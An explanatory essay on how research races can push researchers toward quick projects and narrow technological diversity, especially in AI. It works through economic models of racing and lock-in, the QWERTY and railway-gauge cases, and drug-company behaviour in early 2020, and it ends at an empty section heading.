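# Short-termism in research races and the loss of technological diversity

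## What a research race is and how it might narrow a technology

A research race is a contest in which most of the reward for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Scientists race for credit, companies for customers, and governments for power. Races tend to bring discoveries sooner, but they may also change what people try to discover. Someone who has to finish first has a reason to pick work that can be finished quickly. If enough people do this, a field can end up with one way of doing something when it might have had several. Economists have modelled research races since the 1970s. Since about 2020, some researchers and policy analysts have worried that races are narrowing the range of approaches to artificial intelligence (AI).

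### Rate and direction

Research has a rate, which is how much of it people do, and a direction, which is the problems and approaches they work on. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) illustrates direction with the car, which can run on petrol, steam or electricity. An extra thousand engineers in 1900 would have raised the rate of research on cars, and their choice to work on carburettors or batteries would have affected its direction. Nearly everyone adopted the combustion engine, and by the time its environmental damage was clear, switching had become expensive, which economists call lock-in.

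Technological diversity is the degree to which people pursue different approaches to the same purpose at the same time. A country whose cars, boats and lawnmowers all run on petrol has many products but very little diversity of engines. AI researchers have tried several approaches over the field's history. In the 1950s they wrote logical rules for computers to follow, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, which encoded the know-how of human specialists. Later they turned to programs that learn patterns from data.

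Competition can increase the amount of research in a field while worsening its direction. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that when a field becomes more lucrative, more firms enter it, each firm then cares more about being first, and effort shifts towards projects that are quick but less valuable. An influx of money and talent into a field is therefore not evidence that the people there are working on the right things.

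### Who races, and for what

Two reporters in the same town hear that the mayor is about to resign. Whoever publishes first will get most of the readers, even if the other's story is just as good. Both would write a better piece with another week, but waiting would risk being second. Suppose one of them was also halfway through an investigation of the town's finances. She drops it, although the town needs it more, because she can publish the resignation story tonight.

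People race harder when the reward is split more unequally between winner and loser. If the split were even, they would have no reason to hurry. Real races are often less lopsided than the people in them suppose. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 cases in which teams of biologists had independently worked out the same protein structure. The losing paper still received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, so these cases only just count as races under the definition above.

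Those biologists were in a race for publication, where the prize is recognition through a place in a good journal, citations and the respect of their peers. Money comes later and indirectly, through grants and jobs. Darwin and Wallace were in such a race over natural selection, as were Newton and Leibniz over calculus.

Companies compete for the profit that a patent or a head start can bring. Many people expect a head start in AI to be very profitable. Klinger and colleagues describe the common belief that the leading company will dominate its market and then expand into new ones.

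States compete for power and for a say over the rules. In its *AI Action Plan*, the United States government describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The plan's introduction, which The Hill quoted on its release in July 2025, compares this with the space race. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a language model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues within days that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026) recall that episode in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* to ask how real the race is. The two countries may not even want the same prize. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry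 and partly because of Beijing's priorities. If so, the rivalry might increase the number of approaches worldwide rather than reduce it.

An engineer at a large AI company can be in all of these races at once. She wants her name on the paper, her employer wants to release its product before a rival does, and her government calls the company a national asset. But the races have different prizes and deadlines, so applying evidence about one to another requires an argument. For example, how protein biologists compete for credit is at best weak evidence of how companies compete for customers.

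### Deep learning and the transformer

AI researchers have supposedly crowded into deep learning. Its users show a program large numbers of examples and let it adjust itself, instead of writing rules for it. The program is a network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, with a numerical strength on each link between them. The network produces an answer, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each link contributed to the error, and each strength shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough corrections, the network can handle examples that were not in its training data.

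Most of the key ideas behind neural networks date from the 1950s and 1980s. They became practical at scale only in the 2010s, when large datasets were available and researchers could run the networks on graphics processors, chips developed for video games. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) lists three major breakthroughs since then: AlexNet (a vision model that opened the deep learning era), the transformer, and large language models.

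The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The leading language networks before it were recurrent, meaning they processed a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer compares each word directly with other words in the passage, and training determines how much weight each one gets. Most of these comparisons can run in parallel during training, which suits modern chips. The large language models behind today's chatbots are very big transformers whose basic training is to predict the next piece of text.

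These categories nest, and people who complain that AI has become narrow are often complaining about different levels. In 2022 Klinger and colleagues worried that deep learning was crowding out other methods, such as those based on symbolic logic. In October 2025 Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, worried that transformers were crowding out other neural networks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) focuses on a still smaller category, models that generate their output one piece at a time, whose dominance "narrows the search space". A new kind of neural network could fully resolve Jones's concern without addressing the one Klinger and colleagues raised.

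### The claim about AI

Klinger and colleagues make the claim about races and AI in one short passage. They note a growing perception that races for publication, for markets and between states encourage shortsighted behaviour. The resulting urgency, they write, may lead the people involved to "focus on technologies that generate short-term returns", even when they know of alternatives that would bring more benefit in the long term.

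That last condition is demanding. The claim covers only people who know of something better and leave it alone because it would take too long. A researcher who works on transformers because she thinks they are the best long-run bet may be wrong, but she is not being shortsighted.

Short-termism means choosing work that produces results sooner when other work would be worth more to society even after allowing for the delay. Suppose a quick project will be worth 60 to society in one year and a slow one 100 in three years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they are worth about 55 and 75 today, so choosing the quick one is short-termism. If the slow project instead took fifteen years, it would be worth only about 24 today, and the quick one would be the right choice.

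The choice of discount rate matters in AI because the alternatives can be very slow to pay off. The researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, whom Klinger and colleagues quote, was encouraged that backpropagation had spent decades as mathematics with little use, and thought his own line of work might also need another couple of decades. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a payoff twenty years away has to be nearly seven times as large as an immediate one to break even. At 3 percent, it has to be less than twice as large. Two people who agree on all the facts about a field can therefore disagree about whether it is short-termist because they use different discount rates.

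*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) provides the theory behind the claim, a model in which firms "race to discover easy yet less valuable projects". Klinger and colleagues extend the idea beyond firms to academics and governments. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it needs its own evidence.

They did not supply that evidence or claim to. Their data show whether the topics of AI papers have become less varied, whether companies' research is narrower than universities', and how much influence companies have. The data don't show whether anyone felt a sense of urgency or knew about the alternatives. They call the analysis descriptive and leave causes to later work. Their measurements, which stop in August 2020 and suggest that diversity had levelled off, could be right even if the claim about races is false. They also describe how economies of scale can produce the same result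 without anyone fearing a rival. Once graphics processors had made deep learning practical, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers, and those made deep learning more attractive still.

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay for policymakers based on the same study, makes the claim a little more strongly. It says that research teams and countries in fierce competition "are more likely" to work on the dominant paradigm, dropping the original "may" without adding new evidence. It also describes a different failing, which is choosing the technology that everyone else has chosen rather than choosing technologies with short-term returns. The essay does concede that the study supports no causal statements about companies' influence, and that concentration might simply be making research more efficient.

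### Three failures that people run together

Working too fast means doing the right project badly. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared protein structures that looked likely to attract many citations with others that looked likely to attract few. Biologists finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The biologists had chosen worthwhile proteins and conventional methods, but they stopped early.

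Researchers who choose the wrong approach put their effort into something worth less than the alternative, however carefully they work. Bryan and colleagues studied drug companies in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before large government subsidies arrived. Companies could try to develop a vaccine, which most experts thought harder and more valuable, or a treatment, which was likely to be quicker. They estimate that 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines under the planner's choice, the allocation of research that would yield the most total value. Racing explains the smaller part of that gap. Most of it arises because a vaccine maker captures only a fraction of what a vaccine is worth to everybody else, a problem known as underappropriation.

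When a field explores too few approaches, the problem may be impossible to see in any single project. Jones described this problem in transformer research when he told a conference audience, in remarks that VentureBeat reported, that anyone doing standard AI research should assume that there are "three or four other groups doing something very similar". Each group's project may be perfectly good. Jones blames pressure from investors and the fear of losing to competitors, but he also gives a reason unrelated to racing, which is that transformers work so well that people have stopped looking for something better. He does not say that anyone knows what the better thing is. His example is the researchers who kept refining recurrent networks just before the transformer appeared, and they were not knowingly passing over a superior alternative, because they had no idea that it was coming.

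A field can have one of these problems without the others. Hundreds of firms pursued a wide variety of projects in the Covid-19 effort, but the balance between vaccines and treatments was still wrong. In the opposite case, everyone backs a single approach that turns out to be the best available, and the loss shows only if that approach later stops progressing and there is nothing to switch to. The problems also need different remedies, since more time to check results would improve the protein structures but would not correct the balance between vaccines and treatments.

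### What a judge has to settle

Deciding whether races are doing this kind of damage in a particular field involves answering several questions. Their order matters because a wrong answer early on makes the later answers unreliable.

1. How far should research in this field concentrate on one approach? Without an answer, "narrow" is only a description.
2. Are people passing over slower projects that would be worth more, even after allowing for the delay?
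3. Are they crowding into hot areas, meaning lines of research with a high expected return per researcher, and neglecting the rest? Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, give theoretical reasons to expect it.
4. Does the race to publish change which projects researchers choose, or only how fast they work?
5. Has technological diversity in fact fallen, and at which level: deep learning, transformers or language models?
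6. If it has, did commercial competition cause the fall, or would cheaper hardware and plain success have produced it anyway?
7. Does rivalry between states push research the same way, or does it send countries down different paths?
8. Which remedy fits the failure that the evidence actually supports, and what would show that it had worked?

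## Deciding when research should concentrate on one approach

When everyone in a field works on the same approach, the field may be wasting talent or may have found the right answer. Mathematics, for example, loses little by having no team that works in Roman numerals. How many approaches a field should pursue depends mainly on how much each extra researcher adds to a project and how hard it would be to change approach later.

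### The case for variety

Pursuing several approaches protects a field in case the dominant one fails. If there had been a healthy electric car industry, the world could have moved away from combustion engines sooner, once the damage they do was clear. Klinger and colleagues worry that deep learning has similar weaknesses, including its heavy use of computing power and its errors in situations unlike its training data.

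Different users may also have different needs. Advertisers have plenty of data for a program to learn from, schools have much less, and a doctor may need to know why a program recommends a treatment. The difference in data matters somewhat less now than when Klinger and colleagues described it in 2022, because one large language model can serve many fields that have little data of their own, but this doesn't solve the doctor's problem.

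New ideas often combine old ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, an older technique for working through possible moves and replies. If everyone had abandoned tree search when deep learning became popular, AlphaGo's developers would have had to reinvent it.

A small group that keeps working on an alternative also trains students, maintains software and remembers which ideas have failed. Like fire insurance, this may be worth funding even if nobody ever needs it. But individual researchers have little reason to do this work, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers can either improve the dominant technology or preserve a second-tier one. They choose the dominant technology even when society would be better off if some of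 them preserved the alternative.

All of these are reasons to keep some people on the alternatives. None of them implies an even split.

### The case for concentration

Technological variety can cause inefficiency, as it has on railways. By the 1870s, North American railways were using six common gauges (distances between the rails), and a train built for one could not run on another. Puffert judges in *Path Dependence* that the mixture of gauges has caused much more inefficiency than the choice of a poor one, even though many engineers think the gauge most of the world eventually adopted is too narrow. Spain still has its own gauge because converting the network would cost an estimated $5 billion.

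Researchers who share an approach can use one another's software and data, and a student who trains in one laboratory can start work in the next. Developing a design costs much more than copying it, so one well-developed design may serve a field better than three half-developed ones. People also learn how to improve a design by using it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience with real designs in flight.

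Some projects cannot be divided. Two half-sized particle accelerators cannot do the work of a full-sized one, and a company that splits its chips between two AI models gets two smaller models. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that society should usually fund several projects on the same problem because nobody knows which will succeed. They make an exception when the gains from scale outweigh those from diversifying.

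### How much an extra researcher adds

Suppose a field has ten researchers and two equally difficult open problems. Solving the first is worth 100 and the second 60. Ten researchers would solve either problem in one year on average, and five would take two years. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the chance of success in any given week, which economists call constant returns. As soon as the researchers solve one problem, they all move to the other. The discount rate is 10 percent a year.

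The best plan is to put all ten on the more valuable problem first. If they split evenly, the first discovery arrives just as soon, but which discovery comes first is random. The value of splitting is therefore exactly halfway between the values of the best and worst orders.

Now suppose that researchers get in each other's way. Five researchers still take two years on average, but ten take about seventeen months instead of twelve. Splitting the ten is now better, because five people on each problem make the first discovery sooner than ten people on one.

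| Plan | Value with constant returns | Value with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on the 100 problem first | 140.5 | 133.4 |
| All ten on the 60 problem first | 137.2 | 129.1 |
| Five on each | 138.8 | 136.4 |

Economists who study the direction of research disagree about whether adding researchers to a project brings constant or diminishing returns. Bryan and colleagues assume constant returns, so their planner always works on one project at a time. *On the Direction of Innovation*, by Hopenhayn and Squintani, assumes diminishing returns, so its planner spreads researchers across projects. A field with many projects under way would look unhealthy under the first model but could look healthy under the second. Anyone who uses either model to criticise a field has to show that its assumption fits that field.

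Hopenhayn and Squintani also work out a rule for two researchers who each have one attempt. Let *p* be the chance that one researcher solves a problem and *q* the chance that at least one of two does. Both should work on the more valuable problem only if

(*q* − *p*) × higher value ≥ *p* × lower value.

Two people should both work on the better problem only if the second person adds at least as much value there as she would achieve alone on the other. If each person has an independent 40 percent chance of solving either problem, together they have a 64 percent chance of solving the better one. The second person adds only 24 percentage points there, compared with her 40 percent chance on the other problem, so the better problem has to be worth at least 1.67 times as much to justify putting both people on it.

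Returns diminish even though these two researchers do not obstruct each other, because both may succeed and the second success is worth nothing. The ten researchers with constant returns avoided this loss by moving on as soon as a colleague succeeded. Real researchers have grants, equipment and half-written papers that make it hard to leave a project, so constant returns are probably the exception.

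Secrecy also reduces the return from adding researchers to one approach. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that competing firms often have to complete the same intermediate steps, and each hides its results from the others. If firms shared those results, ten researchers would come closer to doing twice the work of five. Concentrating on a few approaches is therefore less wasteful in a field where people publish quickly than in a secretive one.

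Returns to adding researchers to an approach may also rise before they fall. For example, twenty people might be able to design and build a new kind of computer chip that one person could not. A funder who gives a little money to each of many alternatives may leave all of them too small to succeed.

### When nobody knows which approach will work

The usual argument for variety, that nobody knows which method will work, is weaker than it looks. Suppose ten teams want to solve one problem and have two methods, only one of which can work. They think the favourite has a 70 percent chance of being the right one. The right method takes ten team-years, so ten teams would need one year and five would need two.

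If all ten teams try the favourite first and switch if it fails, they take one year with 70 percent probability and two years otherwise, an average of 1.3 years. If they split evenly, they always take two years. The teams are better off concentrating because choosing the wrong approach delays them by only a year.

The answer changes if the teams cannot switch easily. Suppose nobody has kept up the other method and rebuilding the expertise would take five years. Concentrating now takes 2.8 years on average, which is worse than splitting. A better plan than either is for nine teams to work on the favourite while one keeps the other method going, so that the nine can join it at once if they need to. This takes about 1.4 years on average, because keeping one team in reserve barely slows work on the favourite and removes most of the risk of a long delay.

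A field can thus concentrate heavily on one approach and still be healthy, provided that a competent minority is working on something else. People should worry when a field would take years to switch to another approach.

### How an early lead can become permanent

Using a technology can make it more attractive to the next user, which can turn a small early lead into a permanent one. In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. In the version that Puffert reproduces, the first person gets a payoff of 10 from the technology she prefers and would get 8 from the other. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by 1 for later adopters.

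At first people follow their own tastes, and A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, the benefit of its popularity exceeds the 2-point preference for B, so even people who prefer B choose A, and B gets no more users. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general threshold as the strength of the contrary preference divided by the gain from each adoption.

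One technology always wins, but nobody can tell beforehand which. With these figures, the contest lasts a little over 400 arrivals on average, and a technology ahead by ten has roughly a three-in-four chance of winning. A chance event that brings a technology a few early users can therefore decide the outcome. In AI, the appearance of video-game chips that suited neural networks may have been such an event. If popularity instead made a technology less attractive, for example by raising the price of its materials, the two technologies would share the market and early luck would have no lasting effect.

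Nobody has made a mistake in this case, because half the people would have preferred the losing technology whichever one won. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 to the first user but gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A still better for the second, and nobody adopts B. But B would have been better for anyone arriving after thirty people had adopted it. Over a hundred users, A produces a total value of 1,450, while B would have produced 1,750.

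Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that anyone who understood these payoffs could profit from them. The owner of B could sell it below cost to the first users and charge more later. They also describe how Sony's Betamax video recorder lost an early lead. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, whose larger cassette allowed longer recordings, arrived in 1977 and was outselling it within months.

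This reply works better for products than for research. Sony owned Betamax, but nobody owns neural networks or symbolic logic, so nobody can subsidise the first users of a general approach and recover the money from later ones. The owner of B also needs to know how good it will become. Puffert notes that people seldom know this about a new technology and may become locked in before they find out.

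Liebowitz and Margolis would not call such an outcome inefficient, because nobody could have done better with what they knew. They use the word only for mistakes that people could have avoided. Short-termism would count as such a mistake, but a field can also lose its diversity because nobody knew which approach would turn out best.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the standard QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout succeeded because of timing. Its designer arranged the keys partly to stop an early machine from jamming, although Smithsonian Magazine's *The QWERTY Keyboard Will Never Die* notes that some people trace the layout to the telegraph. Typing schools then happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new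 typists a reason to learn the same layout. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s that seemed much faster in experiments. David repeated a claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior and showed that the experiments favouring the Dvorak layout were unreliable. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page about the layout, describes one of them, a US Navy study, as biased at best and possibly fabricated. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The design expert Donald Norman, whom Puffert consulted, estimates it at about 10 percent. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants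 met their users' needs very efficiently.

The critics have the stronger argument about how much harm QWERTY did. Even a 10 percent advantage falls far short of what would be needed to recover the cost of retraining in ten days, and nobody has shown that the world would gain by switching. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on other layouts, but didn't show that any did. The case therefore gives modest support to the idea that an early lead can last for a century, but very little evidence that QWERTY's lead did much harm.

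Britain's coal wagons are stronger evidence of harm. British railways were still hauling coal in small, antiquated wagons in the mid-twentieth century. According to the historian Peter Scott, whose research Puffert describes, replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries, which another historian had cited in the wagons' defence.

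In both cases people had already adopted the technology, and changing it meant replacing equipment or retraining users. Researchers can often change direction more easily than a railway can, but how much more easily depends on the field. A laboratory that has spent billions on specialised chips may be more like a railway than a mathematician in this respect.

### Whether rivals choose projects that are too similar

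Lock-in concerns what happens after people choose an approach, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin ask whether competitors choose badly in the first place. In their model, two firms work on the same problem, and each decides how unusual its project will be. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, while unusual ones cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it collects its full value. They find that the firms choose projects that are too similar.

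In a simplified case, two firms compete to find a solution worth 100, and the standard method has a 50 percent chance of working. If both use it, they succeed or fail together, and each expects 25, half of the prize half of the time. If one switched to an unusual method with an independent 30 percent chance, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 50 to 65 percent, which is worth 15 to society. But the firm that switched would expect only 22.5, so it keeps using the standard method. The benefit would go to its rival, which would no longer have to share the prize every time the standard method worked.

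Firms are biased against an unusual method only when it looks somewhat less promising or more expensive than the standard one. If it looked just as good, a firm would switch to it, because it would rather win alone than share the win. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise find that firms do not prefer similarity for its own sake. Most neglected approaches do look worse than the standard one, partly because little work has been done on them.

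*The road not taken*, a later paper in the RAND Journal of Economics, finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. It also finds that a market can produce too little variety, too much or the right amount. Even if two rivals' approaches are too similar, merging the firms might therefore leave society with fewer approaches.

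In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, racing can also make researchers take too much risk, rather than too little, even while they work on projects that are too similar. Suppose your rival's project will produce a result between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. You can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. Both average 4.5, but only the best result counts, so the wider range is better for you and for society. It is worth about 0.28 more to you and 0.22 more to society, because part of your gain comes from winning when your rival would otherwise have won. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, you will choose it even though society would be better off if you did not.

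### Questions to ask before calling a field too narrow

- What would another team add to the leading approach? If several groups keep publishing nearly the same result within weeks of each other, probably not much. Llion Jones's remark about duplicated work on transformers would, if accurate, be evidence of this in AI.
- How long would it take to switch? One way to find out is to count the people who can still teach the main alternative and check whether its software still runs.
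- Would the alternatives fail for different reasons? Two designs that need the same chips and the same data offer no protection against a shortage of either.
- Is any alternative big enough to succeed? Ten groups of two people may look diverse in a survey and have no chance of building anything.
- What would people lose by using incompatible tools? The loss was enormous for railways. It may be small for two groups of theorists who read each other's papers.
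- Can anyone profit from supporting an alternative through its early years? If a company owns it, the company may pay for the slow start. If nobody does, the money will probably have to come from a government or a charity.

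## Checking for a rush to quick projects

An inventor who chooses projects well when she is alone could choose the wrong one when she is racing rivals.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, an early draft of their Covid-19 study, give an example with two inventions that serve the same purpose, so that whichever arrives second is worthless. Suppose A is worth 100 but takes a year, while B is worth 30 and is available at once. At a discount rate of 10 percent, A is worth about 91 today, so a lone inventor will work on it. If three companies all work on A, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 30.3, so they still choose A. With a fourth company, each chance is worth only 22.7, and any of them would do better to switch to B. Society then gets B and loses A, even though nobody is impatient and everybody knows that A is better.

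### Two reasons to choose the wrong project

The four companies are engaged in strategic racing. They move to a quicker project because a rival may otherwise finish first, even though inventors receive the full value of what they invent. The 2017 model by Bryan and Lemus also includes underappropriation, where inventors receive less than that full value, which can steer companies toward harder projects instead. If a simple technique would take six months to develop and help hundreds of other inventors, but anybody could copy it, a company may put it off in favor of a difficult project that it can patent. So neither a shortage nor an abundance of ambitious projects is enough to establish whether companies are racing.

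The balance between the two is hard to measure because, as Bryan and Williams (2021) point out in *Innovation*, it depends on the properties of inventions that nobody ends up making. Anyone who suspects a rush to quick work has to estimate the value and difficulty of the slow work that people gave up. Policymakers have the same problem. In an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) posted, Bryan and Lemus warned that patents and prizes "may even generate lower welfare than laissez faire". In the published abstract, they claim only that such policies may fail to steer research well.

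### A vaccine and a drug

Bryan and colleagues illustrate their 2022 model with a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, but only 5 if the drug already exists, because fewer people then need it. The drug is worth 6 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second. Society therefore gets a total of 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does. Companies receive the full social value of their inventions, so underappropriation cannot cause any problem that arises.

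Suppose also that one company would take a year on average to develop the vaccine and six months to develop the drug, or rates of 1 and 2 a year. The rate for each project is proportional to the number of companies working on it. When one invention is finished, all the companies move to the other, and each is equally likely to complete it. The discount rate is 0.1.

Call the number of companies N, the two rates λA and λB, and the discount rate r. Let PA be the value of the vaccine at the moment it arrives first, plus the value at that moment of the drug that will follow. PB is the same total for the opposite order. The planner starts with the vaccine if

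NλA × PA / (r + NλA) ≥ NλB × PB / (r + NλB).

The fractions discount each total for the wait until the first discovery. With two companies, PA is 12.93 and PB is 10.76. The discounted values are 12.31 and 10.50, so the planner chooses the vaccine.

The same condition can be rearranged as

λA × PA + [N(λB − λA) / (r + NλA)] × λA × PA − λB × PB ≥ 0.

The left side is society's margin in favour of the vaccine. For competing companies to stay on the vaccine, the margin has to be larger than zero by a certain amount:

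society's margin ≥ (N − 1)(λBπ1B − λAπ1A).

Here π1A = 10 and π1B = 6 are the values of the vaccine and the drug when each comes first. A company working on the drug can expect first prizes at a rate of 2 × 6 = 12 a year, compared with 1 × 10 = 10 for the vaccine. The second bracket is the difference between these rates, 2, and the condition multiplies it by the number of rivals. A lone company has no rivals, so the racing term is zero and the company makes the same choice as the planner.

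The effect is easier to see from the position of one of two companies. If both work on the vaccine, each can expect half of the 12.31, or 6.16. If one switches to the drug, it has a two-thirds chance of finishing before its rival finishes the vaccine. It then earns 6 and has an even chance of completing the vaccine, for an expected total of 8.38. If the rival finishes first, the company has only an even chance of completing the drug, and that chance is worth 1.46. The weighted average, after a small reduction for the wait, is 5.88. This is less than 6.16, so the company stays with the vaccine.

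With three companies, staying is worth 4.18 and switching is worth 4.19. A company that switches has only a one-half chance of being first, but it also has less to lose, because by staying it could expect only a third of whatever the group discovered on the vaccine.

| Companies | Staying on the vaccine | Switching alone to the drug | Society's margin | Racing term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.69 | 10.04 | 3.45 | 0 |
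| 2 | 6.16 | 5.88 | 3.71 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 3.81 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 6 |

Society's margin barely changes as companies join the race, and with these figures it never exceeds 4. The racing term grows by 2 with each new company.

With three companies, the drug is the better choice whatever the other two do. All three therefore work on it and expect 3.55 each, although they would expect 4.18 each if they all stayed with the vaccine. The first company to switch gains less than 0.02 and reduces the other two's combined earnings by 0.94. Two companies could also both switch to the drug. If one expects the other to work on the drug, it earns 5.25 by doing the same and 5.23 by staying with the vaccine, so both stay with the vaccine only if each trusts the other to stay.

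Under constant returns, the planner always puts everyone on a single project. The three racing companies also all work on one project, so the problem here is that they chose the wrong one, not that they lack variety. If one company has switched and the other two have not, the field is more diverse than the planner would want. Counting approaches would therefore not reveal the problem.

A quick project tempts companies only if its advantage in speed outweighs its disadvantage in value. The drug is twice as fast as the vaccine and worth 60 percent as much, so it meets this condition. If it were only one and a half times as fast, it would bring first prizes at a rate of 9 a year, compared with 10 for the vaccine, and no company would switch to it, however many rivals it had.

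The inventions also have to be substitutes. If each kept its full value whichever came first, society would get 16 in either order and should pursue the drug first, because it comes sooner. The case for the quick project is even stronger if it helps with the slow one, as a language model would if it sped up research on its own replacement.

### When a field becomes more lucrative

Doubling the value of both inventions changes how many companies enter the race, but not which invention a given number of companies prefers. Suppose it costs each company 5 to enter the race for the vaccine and the drug. Two companies enter, work on the vaccine and produce inventions worth 12.3 in total, or 2.3 after both entry costs. A third company would expect to earn only 3.55 before the entry cost, so it stays out.

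If the value of both inventions doubles, four companies enter, and all of them work on the drug. Their inventions are worth 21.5, but entry costs total 20, so society gains only 1.5, less than it did before the doubling. Part of the loss comes from having too many companies and part from their choosing the wrong project. If the same four had worked on the vaccine first, society would have gained 5.3.

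A planner would respond to an influx of researchers in the opposite way, by giving more weight to a project's value and less to its difficulty, because a large group can finish even a difficult project soon.

Non-commercial rivals can also distort the choice of project. A charity that works on the vaccine reduces everyone else's chance of finishing it first, and may push companies towards the drug. In the 2020 draft, Bryan and colleagues add that companies with more research capacity are less likely to switch than small ones. A field with three large laboratories and a hundred small ones may therefore race less than its number of competitors would suggest, although the small ones may still rush.

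### Finishing the right project too soon

Racing can be wasteful even when there is only one project to choose. Suppose a rival will finish an invention worth 100 in a year, and you could finish a month earlier by spending an extra 50. You would win nearly the whole prize, but society would only get the invention a month sooner, which is worth about 0.8 at an annual discount rate of 10 percent.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, proves a general version of this result. Each company chooses how likely it is to have succeeded by each date, and may leave some chance of never succeeding. In equilibrium, its chance of having succeeded by any date is at least as high as the planner would choose, so discovery comes at least as early as it should.

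The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The companies are identical, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize.
- The prize equals the value of the invention to society.
- Costs are convex, and the marginal cost of being more likely to succeed by a deadline tends to rise with that likelihood.
- Certain and immediate success costs more than the prize is worth.
- The planner has to give every company the same plan, so it cannot send some of them home.

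The assumption about the prize is the least realistic. Bryan and Williams report that the social return to research appears to be at least 20 percent a year and much higher than the private return, even after allowing for races. Most fields probably get too little research, so a race that adds some may do good. In the 2020 draft, Bryan and colleagues argue that this defence is weaker for races towards inferior projects, because the companies are moving effort rather than adding it. Whitmeyer's theorem is about timing and total effort. It cannot show whether companies move effort to inferior projects, because the companies in the model have no second project to switch to.

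### Drug companies in early 2020

Covid-19 was an unusual chance for Bryan and colleagues to look for strategic racing in practice, because so many companies started work on one disease within months. The commercial database BioMedTracker recorded what each company was developing, when it began and what it had worked on before.

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Companies then started new projects about six times as often, and the share of vaccines among those projects fell from 46 to 19 percent. The number of new vaccine projects still rose, from about 26 before the declaration to 55 after it, but the number of new treatment projects rose more, from about 30 to 236.

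The newcomers' inexperience cannot fully explain the shift away from vaccines, because experienced companies shifted too. Vaccines made up 76 percent of the experienced companies' projects before the declaration and 51 percent after it. The later entrants did have less experience, as only 19 percent had worked on both a vaccine and a drug for an infectious disease, compared with 45 percent of the earlier ones. Governments had not steered money away from vaccines either. Public funding for vaccines accelerated after the declaration, and by June the two kinds of project had received about the same amount.

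Racing could produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Companies that were especially good at vaccines may have started first, leaving less suitable ones to enter later. A company that already had an antiviral drug could also test it cheaply whether or not it had rivals. In addition, the experienced companies had started only 25 projects before the declaration, and the shift among them is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level after adjusting for company size and age.

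Bryan and colleagues also collected evidence from a programme that advised 65 science-based start-ups on pandemic projects. One start-up had a new vaccine technique that a former head of a large government health body thought far superior to its competitors. By August, half a dozen mentors had told its founders that the field was too crowded for them to succeed. Another start-up had a sensor that detected germs on surfaces faster and more accurately than existing products. The company left Covid-19 work because simpler alternatives, such as strong cleaning products, would reach the market first.

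The sensor is a good example of strategic racing because a cruder substitute drove out a better product. The vaccine start-up is a weaker example because its main problem was that other vaccine developers were further ahead, and they may have been the right people to do the work.

### How much of the gap was racing

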